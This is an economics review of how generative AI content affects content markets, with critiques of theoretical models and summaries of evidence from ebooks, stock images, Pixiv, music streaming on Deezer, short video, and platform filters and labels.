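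Consumer surplus more than quadruples, mostly because people who previously bought nothing start buying AI content. Human creators lose only 1.6 percentage points of market share.

Some of the paper's other figures don't fit this table. The paper states that the average price fell by 72.3%, but the average weighted by the number of buyers fell by 42%, to 1.34. Even if every buyer had chosen AI content, the fall would have been only 53%. The paper also describes the AI price of 1.10 as close to marginal cost, though it gives that cost as 0.05. A caption mentions a massive transfer from producers to consumers, but subtracting consumer surplus from total welfare suggests that producer surplus also tripled, from 0.132 to 0.394.

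More seriously, the parameters listed for this comparison include neither β nor η, so the gain may leave out pollution altogether. In that case, it shows only that consumers benefit from cheaper content when nothing else changes.

The paper's theorem about harm, that cheaper AI lowers total welfare when β is above some value, has a similar weakness. In the proof, the people who care most about quality leave the market. But the penalty is the same for everyone, so the people who gain least from buying should leave first. If one buyer would gain 5 without the penalty and another 0.5, a penalty of 1 drives out only the second. In an appendix to the paper, too, the people who care least about quality leave.

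The researchers simulated the transition with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. Creators learned by trial and error whether to carry on, retrain, adopt AI or leave. Human creators almost disappeared between periods 40 and 60, then a few recovered by moving from technical to creative work. About 18% of the original group, or nine creators, survived.

The researchers searched for settings in which some, but not all, human creators survive, so it is unsurprising that some did. The shift to creative work is also partly due to their assumption that AI improves about five times faster at technical skills than at creative ones. According to a heading on the results chart, the simulation passed four of its six validation checks. The simulation is best read as an illustration of how a market could collapse and partly recover if creators adapt slowly.

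### When the penalty falls on quality

An earlier model by the same Yukun Zhang applied overload to the quality of content instead of its volume. Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, gives a consumer's utility from content of quality q as

θ ln(q) − (δ/2)q²,

where θ is her taste for quality and δ is the strength of overload. An extra unit of quality adds θ/q − δq, which is positive until q reaches √(θ/δ) and negative after that. If θ is 8 and δ is 2, utility peaks at a quality of 2. She gets 1.5 from content of that quality and −4.9 from content twice as good.

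Zhang attributes the second term to the overwhelming amount of content on offer. That would make sense if q were the number of items a person had to deal with, but q is the quality of the content. The formula therefore implies that a platform could reduce overload by lowering the quality of its videos, and it is hard to see why better content would overload anyone.

The derivation also contains a slip. An appendix subtracts a price p for each unit of quality but gives the consumer's best choice as √(θ/δ), which is correct only if the price is zero. With the numbers above and a price of 6, the best quality is 1, but the formula gives 2.

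Zhang also argues that AI causes harm because it can supply unlimited content at almost no cost, so supply must exceed demand and the market can no longer reach an equilibrium. This misreads the supply curve, because producers willing to supply any amount at a given price will supply whatever amount people want to buy at that price.

Suppose consumers buy 100 − 10p items at price p and human creators supply 20 + 10p. Without AI, the price is 4 and people buy 60 items. If AI producers can supply any quantity at a price of 1, the price falls to 1 and people buy 90 items, 60 of them made with AI. Consumer surplus rises from 180 to 405. Human creators lose because they sell 30 items at a price of 1 instead of 60 at a price of 4, but the market doesn't break down. Oversupply must have a different cause, such as producers sharing a fixed pool of revenue.

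In Zhang's simulation, average consumer utility rises after AI arrives and then falls as overload sets in. The simulation takes an "overload threshold" as an input, and raising it improves welfare, so harm from volume beyond a certain point is an assumption of this simulation too. Zhang and Zhang (2026) moved the penalty from quality to volume, which makes the formula easier to interpret, but modelers still have to choose the size of the penalty.

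*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) focuses more on the truth of content than on its volume. It describes a "pollution spiral" in which platforms promote whatever spreads fastest, trust declines, and people grow too tired of checking information to tell good from bad. It also proposes an index to measure the pollution. A spiral would probably make harm grow faster as poor content increased, whereas under the logarithmic penalty harm grows more slowly. The spiral is more relevant to news and advice than to songs, which people can judge by listening.

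### Random search with cheaper or better AI items

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) derive congestion from how people search. They study a stock-image platform that charges the same price for every image, so AI can't help buyers by making images cheaper. In their model, each potential producer can make one item, either by hand or with AI. Each consumer decides whether to visit the platform. Those who visit look at one item picked at random and buy it if it suits them.

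Goldberg and Lam plot the possible outcomes with AI's cost advantage on the horizontal axis and the quality difference, ν, on the vertical axis. ν is how much more or less consumers like the average AI item than the average human-made one. In their simulations, a consumer's liking for a human-made item is equally likely to be anywhere from −24 to 8, and she buys if it is above zero, so a human-made item suits her 25% of the time. An AI item suits her 12.5% of the time if ν is −4, and 50% of the time if ν is 8.

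The share of consumers who visit is

average chance that an item suits + t × share of potential producers who enter,

where t measures how much people like a large platform. The simulations set t at 1. The table below uses their 5,000 potential producers and 4,500 consumers, but the numbers of items are invented. For simplicity, it keeps 1,000 human-made items on the platform throughout.

| What enters | Chance that an item suits | Total sales if t = 1 | Sales per item if t = 1 | Total sales if t = 0 |
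| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25% | 506 | 0.51 | 281 |
| 500 worse AI items (ν = −4) | 21% | 477 | 0.32 | 195 |
| 2,000 worse AI items (ν = −4) | 17% | 575 | 0.19 | 125 |
| 2,000 slightly better AI items (ν = 1) | 27% | 1,061 | 0.35 | 330 |
| 1,000 much better AI items (ν = 8) | 38% | 1,308 | 0.65 | 633 |

With t = 1, the four rows with AI items match four regions of the map. When 500 worse items arrive, consumers are less likely to find something they like, and the market shrinks. If people care less about the size of the platform, fewer of them visit as well. Goldberg and Lam say congestion makes buyers leave in this region.

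When 2,000 of the same items arrive, total sales rise above their original level. The larger selection attracts enough extra visitors to make up for the lower chance that an item suits each of them. Goldberg and Lam say buyers could be better off in this case, because gains from variety may outweigh the lower quality. On their map, a larger cost advantage brings in more items and can therefore turn a shrinking market into a growing one.

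If AI items are slightly better than human-made ones, consumers gain both quality and variety, but so many items enter that each is less likely to sell. The stock-image market fits this case, according to Goldberg and Lam's data. If AI items are much better, sales per item rise too, and AI is likely to displace all human creators.

Adding 500 worse items hurts the market but adding 2,000 helps it, because the chance of finding something suitable can't fall below 12.5%, however many of these items arrive, while the attraction of a larger platform keeps growing. That attraction is an assumption. Someone who looks at one random item can't get a better match from a larger selection, so without t, variety would have no value in the model. Goldberg and Lam derive the harm from congestion but assume the benefit of variety, whereas Zhang and Zhang assume the harm.

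The last column of the table drops this assumption. Sales then fall whenever AI items are worse than human-made ones and rise whenever they are better. A positive t is reasonable for stock images, since buyers want pictures that nobody else has used. It is harder to defend for a video platform with billions of videos, where viewers would hardly notice a larger catalogue.

The model probably also understates how much quality matters, because it measures the value of a visit by the chance of a purchase. When ν falls from 0 to −4, that chance halves, but consumers also like the items they buy half as much on average, so the expected benefit of looking at an AI item falls to a quarter of what it was.

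Goldberg and Lam make two other assumptions that limit how far their results apply to platforms with recommenders. First, they assume that consumers see AI items in proportion to their numbers, as they would in an unsorted catalogue. They point out that better matching could move the boundary between the region where buyers leave and the region where the benefits of variety dominate. Second, they assume that the people who can produce most cheaply by hand face the highest costs with AI, so skilled creators benefit least from it. If AI also made skilled creators more productive, its entry would look better for both those creators and consumers.

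### Why middling AI content may do the most harm

In a study published in the Journal of Marketing Research, Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu model a content market where both novices and professionals can use AI, as the tools improve from low quality to expert level. The University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026) describes their results. Poor tools let novices flood the market with barely acceptable work, often called slop. This congests recommendation systems, and both consumers and professionals lose because good content becomes harder to find. Better tools let novices make better content for consumers, and professionals can use them to improve work that was already good.

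The harm depends on consumers being unable to tell who made what. Zou says it would disappear if they could clearly identify professionals' work and go straight to it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) finds that rules requiring creators to disclose AI use raise the total quality of content when AI work is worse than human work, and lower it when AI work is better.

The University of Florida account describes the harmful content as both "low-quality" and "middling". The difference matters because a recommender can easily reject terrible content but may fail to reject content that is almost good enough. In an invented example, separate from the published model, a platform has 1,000 professional items worth 1 each and 10,000 AI items. The recommender lets through 90% of the professional items, and more of the AI items as their quality approaches professional level.

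| Worth of an AI item | AI items let through | Average worth of an item in the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 14.4% | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 44.1% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 1.18 |

The feed is worst when AI items are worth about 0.4, because the recommender rarely lets through worse items and better ones do less damage when shown. Improving AI tools can therefore harm consumers at first and help them later. If the recommender let through 90% of all items regardless of quality, the feed would be worst when AI items were worthless, so improving them would not cause this initial harm.

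The need to make a profit can keep out poor content, as a filter would. In Goldberg and Lam's model, nobody buys an AI item if ν is −8, so nobody has a reason to make one. Content does harm only if it is good enough to earn back its cost. As that cost falls, worse content becomes profitable.

Professionals lose in the middle of the table even though their work hasn't changed. When AI items are worth 0.4, 1,440 of them get through alongside 900 professional items, so professionals' share of the feed falls from 100% to 38%. When AI items are worth 1, consumers are as well off as at the start, but professionals have only 9% of the feed. For professionals to gain as well, better tools would have to raise the worth of their own items or bring in new viewers.

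### Competing for the same views

AI entry can also harm consumers by driving out human creators whose work they value. Yao and colleagues model competition between human and AI creators as a generalised Tullock contest, in which competitors spend effort to win a prize. They conclude from theory and simulations that the two can coexist stably. In the simpler textbook form of the contest, however, coexistence can be fragile.

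Suppose a recommender divides $100 of revenue between creators in proportion to their effort. If there is one human and one AI producer, the human's share works out as

AI's cost per unit of effort / (AI's cost + human's cost).

If a human and an AI producer both pay $1 per unit of effort, each gets $50 of the $100 in revenue, spends $25 on effort and keeps $25. If the AI's cost falls to 5 cents, the human still gets 4.8% of the revenue, or $4.76, but she spends $4.54 to earn it. She stays in the market, but her profit falls from $25 to 23 cents.

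A second AI producer with the same costs as the first would drive out the human producer. Competition between the two AI producers would raise their combined effort to 1,000 units. An extra unit would then earn about 10 cents but cost the human a dollar. To stay in the contest, she would need viewers to value each unit of her effort more than ten times as much as a unit of AI effort.

The recommender's design can change this result. If it divides views in proportion to the square root of effort, the human gets 18% of them against one AI producer. Further AI producers can't drive her out, because a small enough effort always earns more than it costs. Fixed costs, such as the price of a camera, could still make her quit.

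Such a rule doesn't necessarily benefit consumers. It keeps AI content from swamping other work if AI producers put most of their effort into volume, but it sends viewers to worse items if that effort goes into quality.

### What decides the sign

| Model | What decides whether AI entry helps or harms |
| --- | --- |
| *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* | Whether the chosen penalty outweighs the gains from lower prices |
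| Zhang | Whether quality is above or below √(θ/δ), and whether lower prices make up for any loss |
| Goldberg and Lam | Whether AI items are better than human-made ones and, if not, how much people like a large platform |
| Zou, Shi and Wu | How good AI tools are, when consumers can't tell who made the content |
| Yao and colleagues | For human creators, whether they can still earn enough to stay. The effect on consumers depends on how much they value what is lost |

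The two models that assume a penalty differ most from the others in their predictions for very good AI content. They predict that people lose out even when AI content is excellent, because volume itself does harm. In a model based on congestion, AI items that are as good as everything else do no harm to the feed, however many there are. The predictions also differ for people who watch or read only human-made work. A volume penalty implies that these people become worse off as AI content grows, even if their feeds stay the same, while congestion harms them only if good human-made work becomes harder to find or its makers stop producing it.

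## Measured effects of extra content and of AI entry

To test these models against real markets, researchers have to distinguish congestion from ordinary competition. An old product may lose buyers because they prefer a new one (competition) or because they no longer come across the old one (congestion). Sales figures look the same in both cases.

### Congestion in an app store

The clearest measurement of congestion comes from a market without generative AI. *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2024) studied Google Play, the Android app store. In March 2014, Google replaced its six game categories with 18 and left the categories for other apps unchanged. Categories mattered a great deal at the time. An earlier draft, *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2021), cites a survey in which 58% of Android users said they discovered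 apps through general browsing in the store.

The redesign gave categories clearer names and left fewer games in each one to compete for places on its best-seller and featured lists. To isolate the second effect, Ershov looked at categories that Google had split in two, such as Card & Casino, which became Card and Casino. Both new categories had clearer names, but Casino had fewer games, and downloads of its games rose more. Downloads also rose more for action games, the smaller of the two categories formed from Arcade & Action.

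This is good evidence of congestion, because the split changed which games were listed together without changing which games existed. If casino games had been losing players only because people preferred card games, moving the card games to another list would have made little difference.

The number of new games each month then rose by 34% relative to other apps, and their quality fell, judging by user ratings and other measures. To value these changes, Ershov estimated a demand model in which an app's appeal can depend on how many other apps share its category, a factor the logit studies described earlier leave out. He found that congestion removed 40% of what consumers gained from the extra variety.

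In the draft, whose figures predate the published ones, extra variety was worth 8.7 cents a month to each consumer, or roughly $100 million a year across the United States. Congestion cost consumers $44 million of this, and the lower quality of the new games cost another $7 million. The American Economic Association's *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), a summary of the published paper, puts the total gain from the redesign and the added variety at nearly $70 million a year before congestion. Congestion cut that gain almost in half.

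The extra games still left consumers better off overall. We can't tell from one episode how many more games it would have taken to reverse that, because different assumptions about how the harm from congestion grows fit the same measurement. Suppose the number of games grows by a third, the value of variety rises with the logarithm of that number, and congestion removes 40% of the gain. If the harm also grows with the logarithm, consumers will always keep 60% of the gain. If each extra game instead does the same amount of harm, consumers are best off with about 2.9 times the original number of games, and beyond about 6.4 times they are worse off than at the start.

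The 40% figure may not apply to a modern feed either. Google Play's search function was unreliable in those years and users could not filter a category by rating, so they depended heavily on a few lists with limited space. Ershov told the American Economic Association that platforms can reduce congestion by using machine learning to predict what people want. But even a simple app cost a few thousand dollars to develop, a barrier that AI producers of songs or short books don't face. That expense would have discouraged anyone who expected to earn only a few cents from an app.

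### How many AI books there are, and who reads them

Books provide the most detailed evidence on AI content. Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks by searching all 30 of Amazon's categories month by month. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. Growth varied widely by category. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month in 2022, while releases of books on education and teaching fell slightly.

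Amazon disputed the scale of the increase, saying that its internal metrics did not show that level of growth, but it would not share its figures (FlowingData, 2026, summarising a *New York Times* report). Registrations of new books in the United States fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, though many self-published authors never register. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 39% rise in registered self-published titles in 2025.

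AI detection also supports Reimers and Waldfogel's count. They ran about the first 1,000 words of 48,193 books through Pangram Labs' detection software, which found almost no AI text in books released before 2023. It found some in 23% of the books released in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Applying these shares to all releases leaves 1.2 to 1.5 million human-written books a year, close to the 1.3 million released in 2022, so AI books account for most of the growth since then.

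Most AI books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's usage by its number of ratings, projected to six years after release to compare books of different ages. An AI book gets about 61% fewer ratings than a human-written one in the same category and month, and its average score is 0.2 stars lower. Much of the usage gap reflects differences between authors who use AI and those who don't, since only 35 to 40% of the gap remains when comparing books by the same author.

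Reimers and Waldfogel compared book categories where releases grew quickly with categories where they grew slowly. Growth made no detectable difference to the top 200 new books in each category and month. If the extra books had been as good on average as the old ones, these top books should have improved as releases grew. Below rank 600, a category with 10% more releases had about 12% more ratings for the book at a given rank, so the influx did improve the middle of the market.

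AI may still have produced some outstanding books, because a brilliant novel that nobody found would have few ratings and would count as poor. Congestion could therefore hide some of the benefit of new books, as well as harming the old ones.

### What the surplus estimates leave out

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate what AI books were worth to readers by using a nested logit model to compare the surplus from each year's releases with and without the AI books. In the May 2026 version of their paper, AI books raised surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025.

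These gains depend almost entirely on two numbers, σ and the AI books' share of all usage, a. In the nested logit, books with a share a of usage supply a share a of the sum inside the surplus formula, so removing them leaves 1 − a of it. When most people choose none of the books, surplus is roughly proportional to that sum raised to the power 1 − σ. This gives

gain from AI books ≈ 1/(1 − a)^(1−σ) − 1.

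With σ at the researchers' value of 0.443, we can work backwards from the published gains to the usage shares behind them:

| Year | AI share of releases | Gain in surplus | Implied AI share of usage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 23% | 0.44% | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 34% | 3.26% | 5.6% |
| 2025 | 53% | 7.23% | 11.8% |

If AI books had been as popular as human-written ones in 2025, the gain would have been about 52%. The percentages compare AI books only with other new releases from the same year. Readers could choose older books too, so the gain was a smaller share of everything they got from reading.

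This method can't detect congestion. If AI books account for 12 of every 100 books read, it estimates a gain of about 7% both when their readers would otherwise have read nothing and when they settled for AI books because better novels had slipped down the search results.

We need to know what happened to usage of human-written books to tell whether congestion cancelled readers' gains from AI entry. In the model without congestion, AI entry on the scale of 2025 raises total usage by about 7% and reduces usage of human-written books by about 5% through ordinary competition. If congestion cancelled the whole gain to readers, total usage would not rise, and usage of human-written books would fall by about 12%. So stable usage of human-written books is evidence against congestion, but only if researchers can measure it precisely enough to distinguish a 5% loss from a 12% one.

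Reimers and Waldfogel found that both the number of human-written books and their usage stayed roughly the same as AI spread. That rules out a collapse, but probably not a 12% loss. Books from December 2025 had only about four months of ratings, which the researchers had to project to six years. The mix of authors also changed. Over 40% of the 2023–25 books by authors who first published after 2022 contain AI, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors, and among returning authors, the less successful ones use it more. The people still writing without AI are probably a stronger group than before. The average usage of their books should then have risen, so there could be a loss even though the average stayed stable.

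There is better evidence that AI has not driven human authors out. Authors who first published between 2010 and 2022 have released more books since 2024, after allowing for how output usually changes over a career. In the abstract of their latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel add that previously active authors kept their non-AI output stable.

The estimated gain to readers has changed a lot between versions. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) estimates a gain of about 5% for the books of 2023–25 compared with those of 2020–22, or about 10% if releases stayed at three times their old level. It also estimates that the fall in average quality would have cut surplus by 13% if the number of books had stayed at 3.6 million, but that the increase to 6.7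 million more than made up for it. The latest abstract says that AI books raised surplus "only modestly" and gives no figure. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain even before subtracting losses from congestion.

### Falling revenue for human-written novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues found signs that human authors are losing market share in self-published genre fiction. They matched a sample of 14,419 books released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 to daily sales records from a large publisher, and ran AI detection on each book's full text instead of a preview. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but 12% of sales in the first three months after release. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

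The most successful of these books earned $643,000 from about 80,000 sales in a year. By the end of the period, 31% of the books newly entering the top 25 in their genre had more than 25% AI text. The rankings included only the sampled books, not everything on Amazon.

In the paper's sample, the number of books in the catalogue grew 38-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. Much of the catalogue growth was bound to happen because the sample has no books from before 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have reached 13 times its first-quarter size by the 13th quarter. Revenue would have grown much less if books sell mainly when they are new, so the comparison is less informative than it looks.

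Comparing each book's revenue up to 90 days after release, including pre-orders, avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the average didn't fall only because low-earning AI books were added. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre AI entered last and to the smallest extent, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%.

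This pattern is consistent with AI books taking revenue from human authors, but it doesn't prove that they did. A single genre can boom for unrelated reasons, and revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the stable usage that Reimers and Waldfogel found, because the two studies measure different things. Reimers and Waldfogel cover every category of ebook and project ratings over six years, while this study covers genre fiction that sold at least occasionally and counts revenue from the first few months. Human-written novels could keep their readers in the long run while selling more slowly at first or at lower prices. Full-text detection also finds AI in books whose opening pages are human-written, so some books that Reimers and Waldfogel class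 as human may contain AI-generated text.

Even if AI books caused the fall in revenue, readers may not be worse off. Revenue per item falls whenever the number of items grows faster than total revenue, whether the new items are good or bad. Chakrabarty and colleagues say readers might benefit from more variety and lower prices, which leaves the net effect on welfare unclear.

Readers also had little chance to avoid AI books, because none of the sampled books disclosed whether they contained AI text. In genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, the lead in sales share that human-written books held over AI books was 8.5 percentage points smaller. One possible reason is that subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar book.

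The best-selling AI books also resemble existing books more than human-written best-sellers do. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books and 38% in the 50 top-earning human-written ones. If AI books mostly rework what readers already have, the logit model overstates their value, as it does for any close imitation. Shared phrases are only a rough measure of reworking, since two novels can use the same phrases and tell different stories.

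### Images: more sales but fewer human artists

Stock images allow a cleaner comparison because one large platform let AI images into some of its markets but not others. Goldberg and Lam studied the platform after it began accepting AI images in December 2022. For legal reasons, it continued to ban AI images that contained brand names, so branded images serve as a control group, showing roughly what would have happened in the other markets without AI. The platform also required artists to label AI images, so the researchers did not have to rely on detection software.

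They estimate the following changes relative to the control group:

| Monthly outcome | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Active artists | +88% |
| Artists working without AI | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Variety of images | +28% to +35% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Quality of new images | +2% |

Quality here means a model's prediction of how well an image will sell. Artists produced about 4,900 more images a month in total, even though they made about 800 fewer non-AI images. Sales of non-AI images also fell substantially.

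The average image became less likely to sell, because output grew twice as fast as sales. Like falling revenue per book, that alone doesn't show congestion. The rise in total sales is evidence against severe congestion, since buyers would probably have bought less if good images had become much harder to find. Prices can't explain the rise, because the platform charges the same for every image. Goldberg and Lam conclude that AI probably benefits some consumers, but they don't do a full welfare analysis.

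The estimates would overstate the growth AI caused if artists stopped making branded images in order to make AI ones, because this switch would shrink the control group.

The quality of the images sold rose much less in large markets than in small ones. Goldberg and Lam suggest this may indicate some congestion, but saturation could also explain it, since large markets may have had less room to improve. A fall in the quality of the images buyers chose would be stronger evidence of congestion.

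This platform was also unusually well protected against poor content because its staff reviewed every submission for technical quality and originality to keep out spam. Its customers value novelty more than most video viewers do. The results show that AI entry can go well on a platform that screens submissions, but they provide little evidence about platforms that accept nearly everything.

The effect on artists was less favourable on Pixiv, a website for anime and manga artwork. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Jin, 2025) describes a study by Jin, Kim and Lee, which found that creators' output and the attention they received from viewers both fell significantly after a major image generator launched in October 2022. Professionals and the most productive creators were worse off, while less productive creators gained attention and posted more.

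Creators lost more in the kinds of art that AI entered most heavily, which suggests that competition from AI partly caused their losses. But creators whose work had a noticeable human touch benefited from the launch. The researchers suggest that the spread of AI images made viewers appreciate human work more, which would mean that some viewers could still find it.

The loss of attention does not show whether viewers were worse off, since they may have preferred the AI images or had more trouble finding the artists they liked. The fall in professionals' output is more worrying because it could reduce the supply of good work in the long run, even if viewers are content at first.

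Stock-image artists left a market where sales and measured quality were rising, while established authors kept writing as readers largely ignored most AI books. One plausible reason for the difference is that AI images were better substitutes for human work than AI books were. If so, how many human creators leave is a poor measure of harm to consumers, at least in the short run, because creators lose most when consumers like the AI alternative.

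### Music: many uploads but little listening

Deezer publishes AI's share of both uploads and listening. Music In Africa reports the figures for November 2025 in *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, for January 2026 in *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and for April in *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) gives the number of tracks for April.

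| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | up to 85% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | about 85% |

By June 2026 the count had reached the 90,000 a day mentioned earlier. We Rave You applies the 85% to tracks, but the other reports apply it to streams. The January fraud figure covers all of 2025.

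Most fraudulent streams come from bots that play tracks to collect royalties, so they don't count as genuine listening. If AI tracks get 1 to 3% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up only 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams. About 8% of streams across the catalogue are fraudulent, and excluding them all puts AI tracks at 0.16 to 0.49% of genuine listening. At the upper figure, someone who plays ten songs an evening would hear a detected AI track about once every three weeks.

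These tracks therefore take up very little of listeners' attention on Deezer, despite their share of uploads. A pollution penalty that grew with the number of uploads would greatly overstate the harm. But their small share of listening is little evidence of how well Deezer's ordinary recommender rejects poor songs, since the company excludes the AI tracks it detects. It shows that the exclusion works on those tracks, but not how many of them people would have enjoyed, or how many AI tracks go undetected and count as human.

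Even without the exclusion, AI tracks would have a smaller share of streams than of uploads, because uploads are new songs and much of what people play is old. Suppose songs from the past year receive 10% of genuine streams and 40% of those songs are AI-generated. If listeners treated them like any other new songs, AI tracks would get 4% of genuine streams. Most human amateurs probably have few listeners too, so it would be fairer to compare AI tracks with new human tracks from unknown artists.

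Fraud may explain much of the rest. Deezer said in November 2025 that fraud was the main motive behind most uploads of fully AI-generated music. A producer who plans to use bots needs enough songs to spread the fake plays across, but doesn't need people to like them.

This kind of fraud harms musicians, though it may not affect what listeners hear. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that streaming platforms pay royalties from a finite pool, so fraudulent payments leave less for everyone else. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay artists according to their share of total streams. If 2% of streams went to AI tracks, and a service failed to catch the 85% of those streams that were fraudulent, the fraudsters would collect $1.7 million from a pool of $100 million. Deezer prevents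 this loss when it detects the fraud, because it pays no royalties on those streams.

The YouTube figures given earlier do not allow the same comparison for video. YouTube counts the channels that use its AI creation tools, but this count does not give AI's share of uploads or viewing, and a channel may use the tools for only part of a video.

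## Raising the limit: better filters, labels, fees and upload caps

Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so adding more of them does little harm to its listeners. The point at which extra content becomes harmful therefore depends partly on what the platform does. Under the feed precision formula, a platform can raise precision by letting through a smaller share of poor items or by reducing the number that arrive. It can also label AI content so that consumers can do some of the sorting.

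### Filters that hold back poor content

The best evidence of how a recommender handles AI content comes from short video. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese platform that has over 400 million daily users and gave creators its own AI video tool in early 2024. From June 2024 to May 2025, AI videos made up about 30% of uploads to one of the platform's channels. The share of viewings that lasted beyond a minimum length was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos than for similar human-made ones. Creators who took up AI made up for this by uploading more, and got about as many total views as similar creators who didn't use it.

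The recommender showed AI videos to fewer people than similar human-made ones, and cut the exposure of new AI videos further as their number grew. Viewers' engagement per video stayed about the same. This pattern is consistent with the recommender letting through a smaller share of AI videos as more arrived. An algorithm that relied on how viewers in general had reacted showed fewer AI videos than one that relied on each viewer's own reactions.

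This was not an experiment, so engagement may have held up for another reason, such as improvements in the AI tool. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. And a recommender that works well when AI videos are 30% of uploads may fail when they are 95%.

A more accurate recommender can also lead creators to produce less. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, model creators who choose how much to produce. Suppose two creators compete for two viewers, each of whom prefers a different creator. Each viewer's attention is worth $100 to the creators, and an item costs $1 to make. If the recommender ignores taste and divides views by number of items, each creator makes 50 items. If it gives each viewer's favourite creator 90% of that viewer's attention when both creators make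 the same amount, each makes only 18, because extra uploads now win few views from the other creator.

Yao and colleagues count the fall in output as a loss because their welfare measure includes a bonus for volume. That bonus should be close to zero on a saturated platform, and negative on a congested one if the lost items would have been poor. In that case, the fall in output would be a second benefit of accuracy.

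Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a field experiment, reported in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*. They worked with a large video platform that earns most of its money from advertising and doesn't pay creators. For eight days in January 2021, they removed a random 15% of the most popular creators from the recommendations of a tenth of its users. These users spent 1.34% less time watching than a control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos. The platform had not made these users' own videos more popular, so they probably uploaded more because seeing fewer popular creators made them less discouraged about competing.

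Zeng and colleagues conclude that platforms should often recommend less popular creators, because uploads supply the platform with content and keep its users involved. This argument is weaker for a platform that already has billions of videos. In the earlier logit table, adding 2.71% more items to a catalogue of 10,000 equally good ones would raise the surplus by only about 0.3%. Favouring popular creators may therefore suit viewers better and reduce congestion, though a platform that never showed newcomers would miss the good ones.

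The full effect of changing a recommender is hard to predict because the system learns from how people respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of users' recommendations. The campaign raised their total use of the platform by about 2% and their use at night by nearly 15% during the week it ran, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The researchers attribute this to the recommender adapting. A new filter for AI content could likewise change much more of the feed than the items it removes.

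Generative AI could do some of the filtering. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)-Based Recommender Addressing Contribution Pollution and Information Cacophony* (Malgonde, 2025) proposes such a recommender for platforms where contributions have grown disproportionately, and tests it in a simulation using data from Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Overflow. A filter built to serve the user instead of the platform would not need to keep her scrolling. But it could choose only among items the platform made available to it, and it would lack the platform's records of how other people had reacted.

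### Labels and the temptation to hide AI use

Zou, Shi and Wu recommend that platforms label AI content clearly. According to the University of Florida account, labels would help professionals stand out and help consumers decide what to watch before they give up on a platform. In the researchers' model, the harm arises because consumers can't tell who made what, and a reliable label removes that cause.

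*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that YouTube already requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, Meta labels AI material, and TikTok labels some of it automatically. YouTube says disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, and Spotify says it doesn't rank music lower for responsible disclosure of AI use.

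Under such rules, a label changes what people see only if they act on it. In a feed that plays automatically, viewers have already watched part of a video by the time they read its label. Labels save more attention if viewers can filter out everything that carries them. Deezer has added a toggle for filtering AI music, and Pixiv lets users filter AI images out of their searches and ranks those images separately.

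Amazon asks authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations, but Reimers and Waldfogel note that it does not show buyers the answers. Publishers Weekly reports that Amazon counts a work as AI-generated even if its author substantially edited the AI's draft. Authors need not disclose "AI-assisted" work, which Amazon treats as a separate category. The definition is awkward because a carefully revised AI translation counts as AI-generated, even though it may be better than many human ones.

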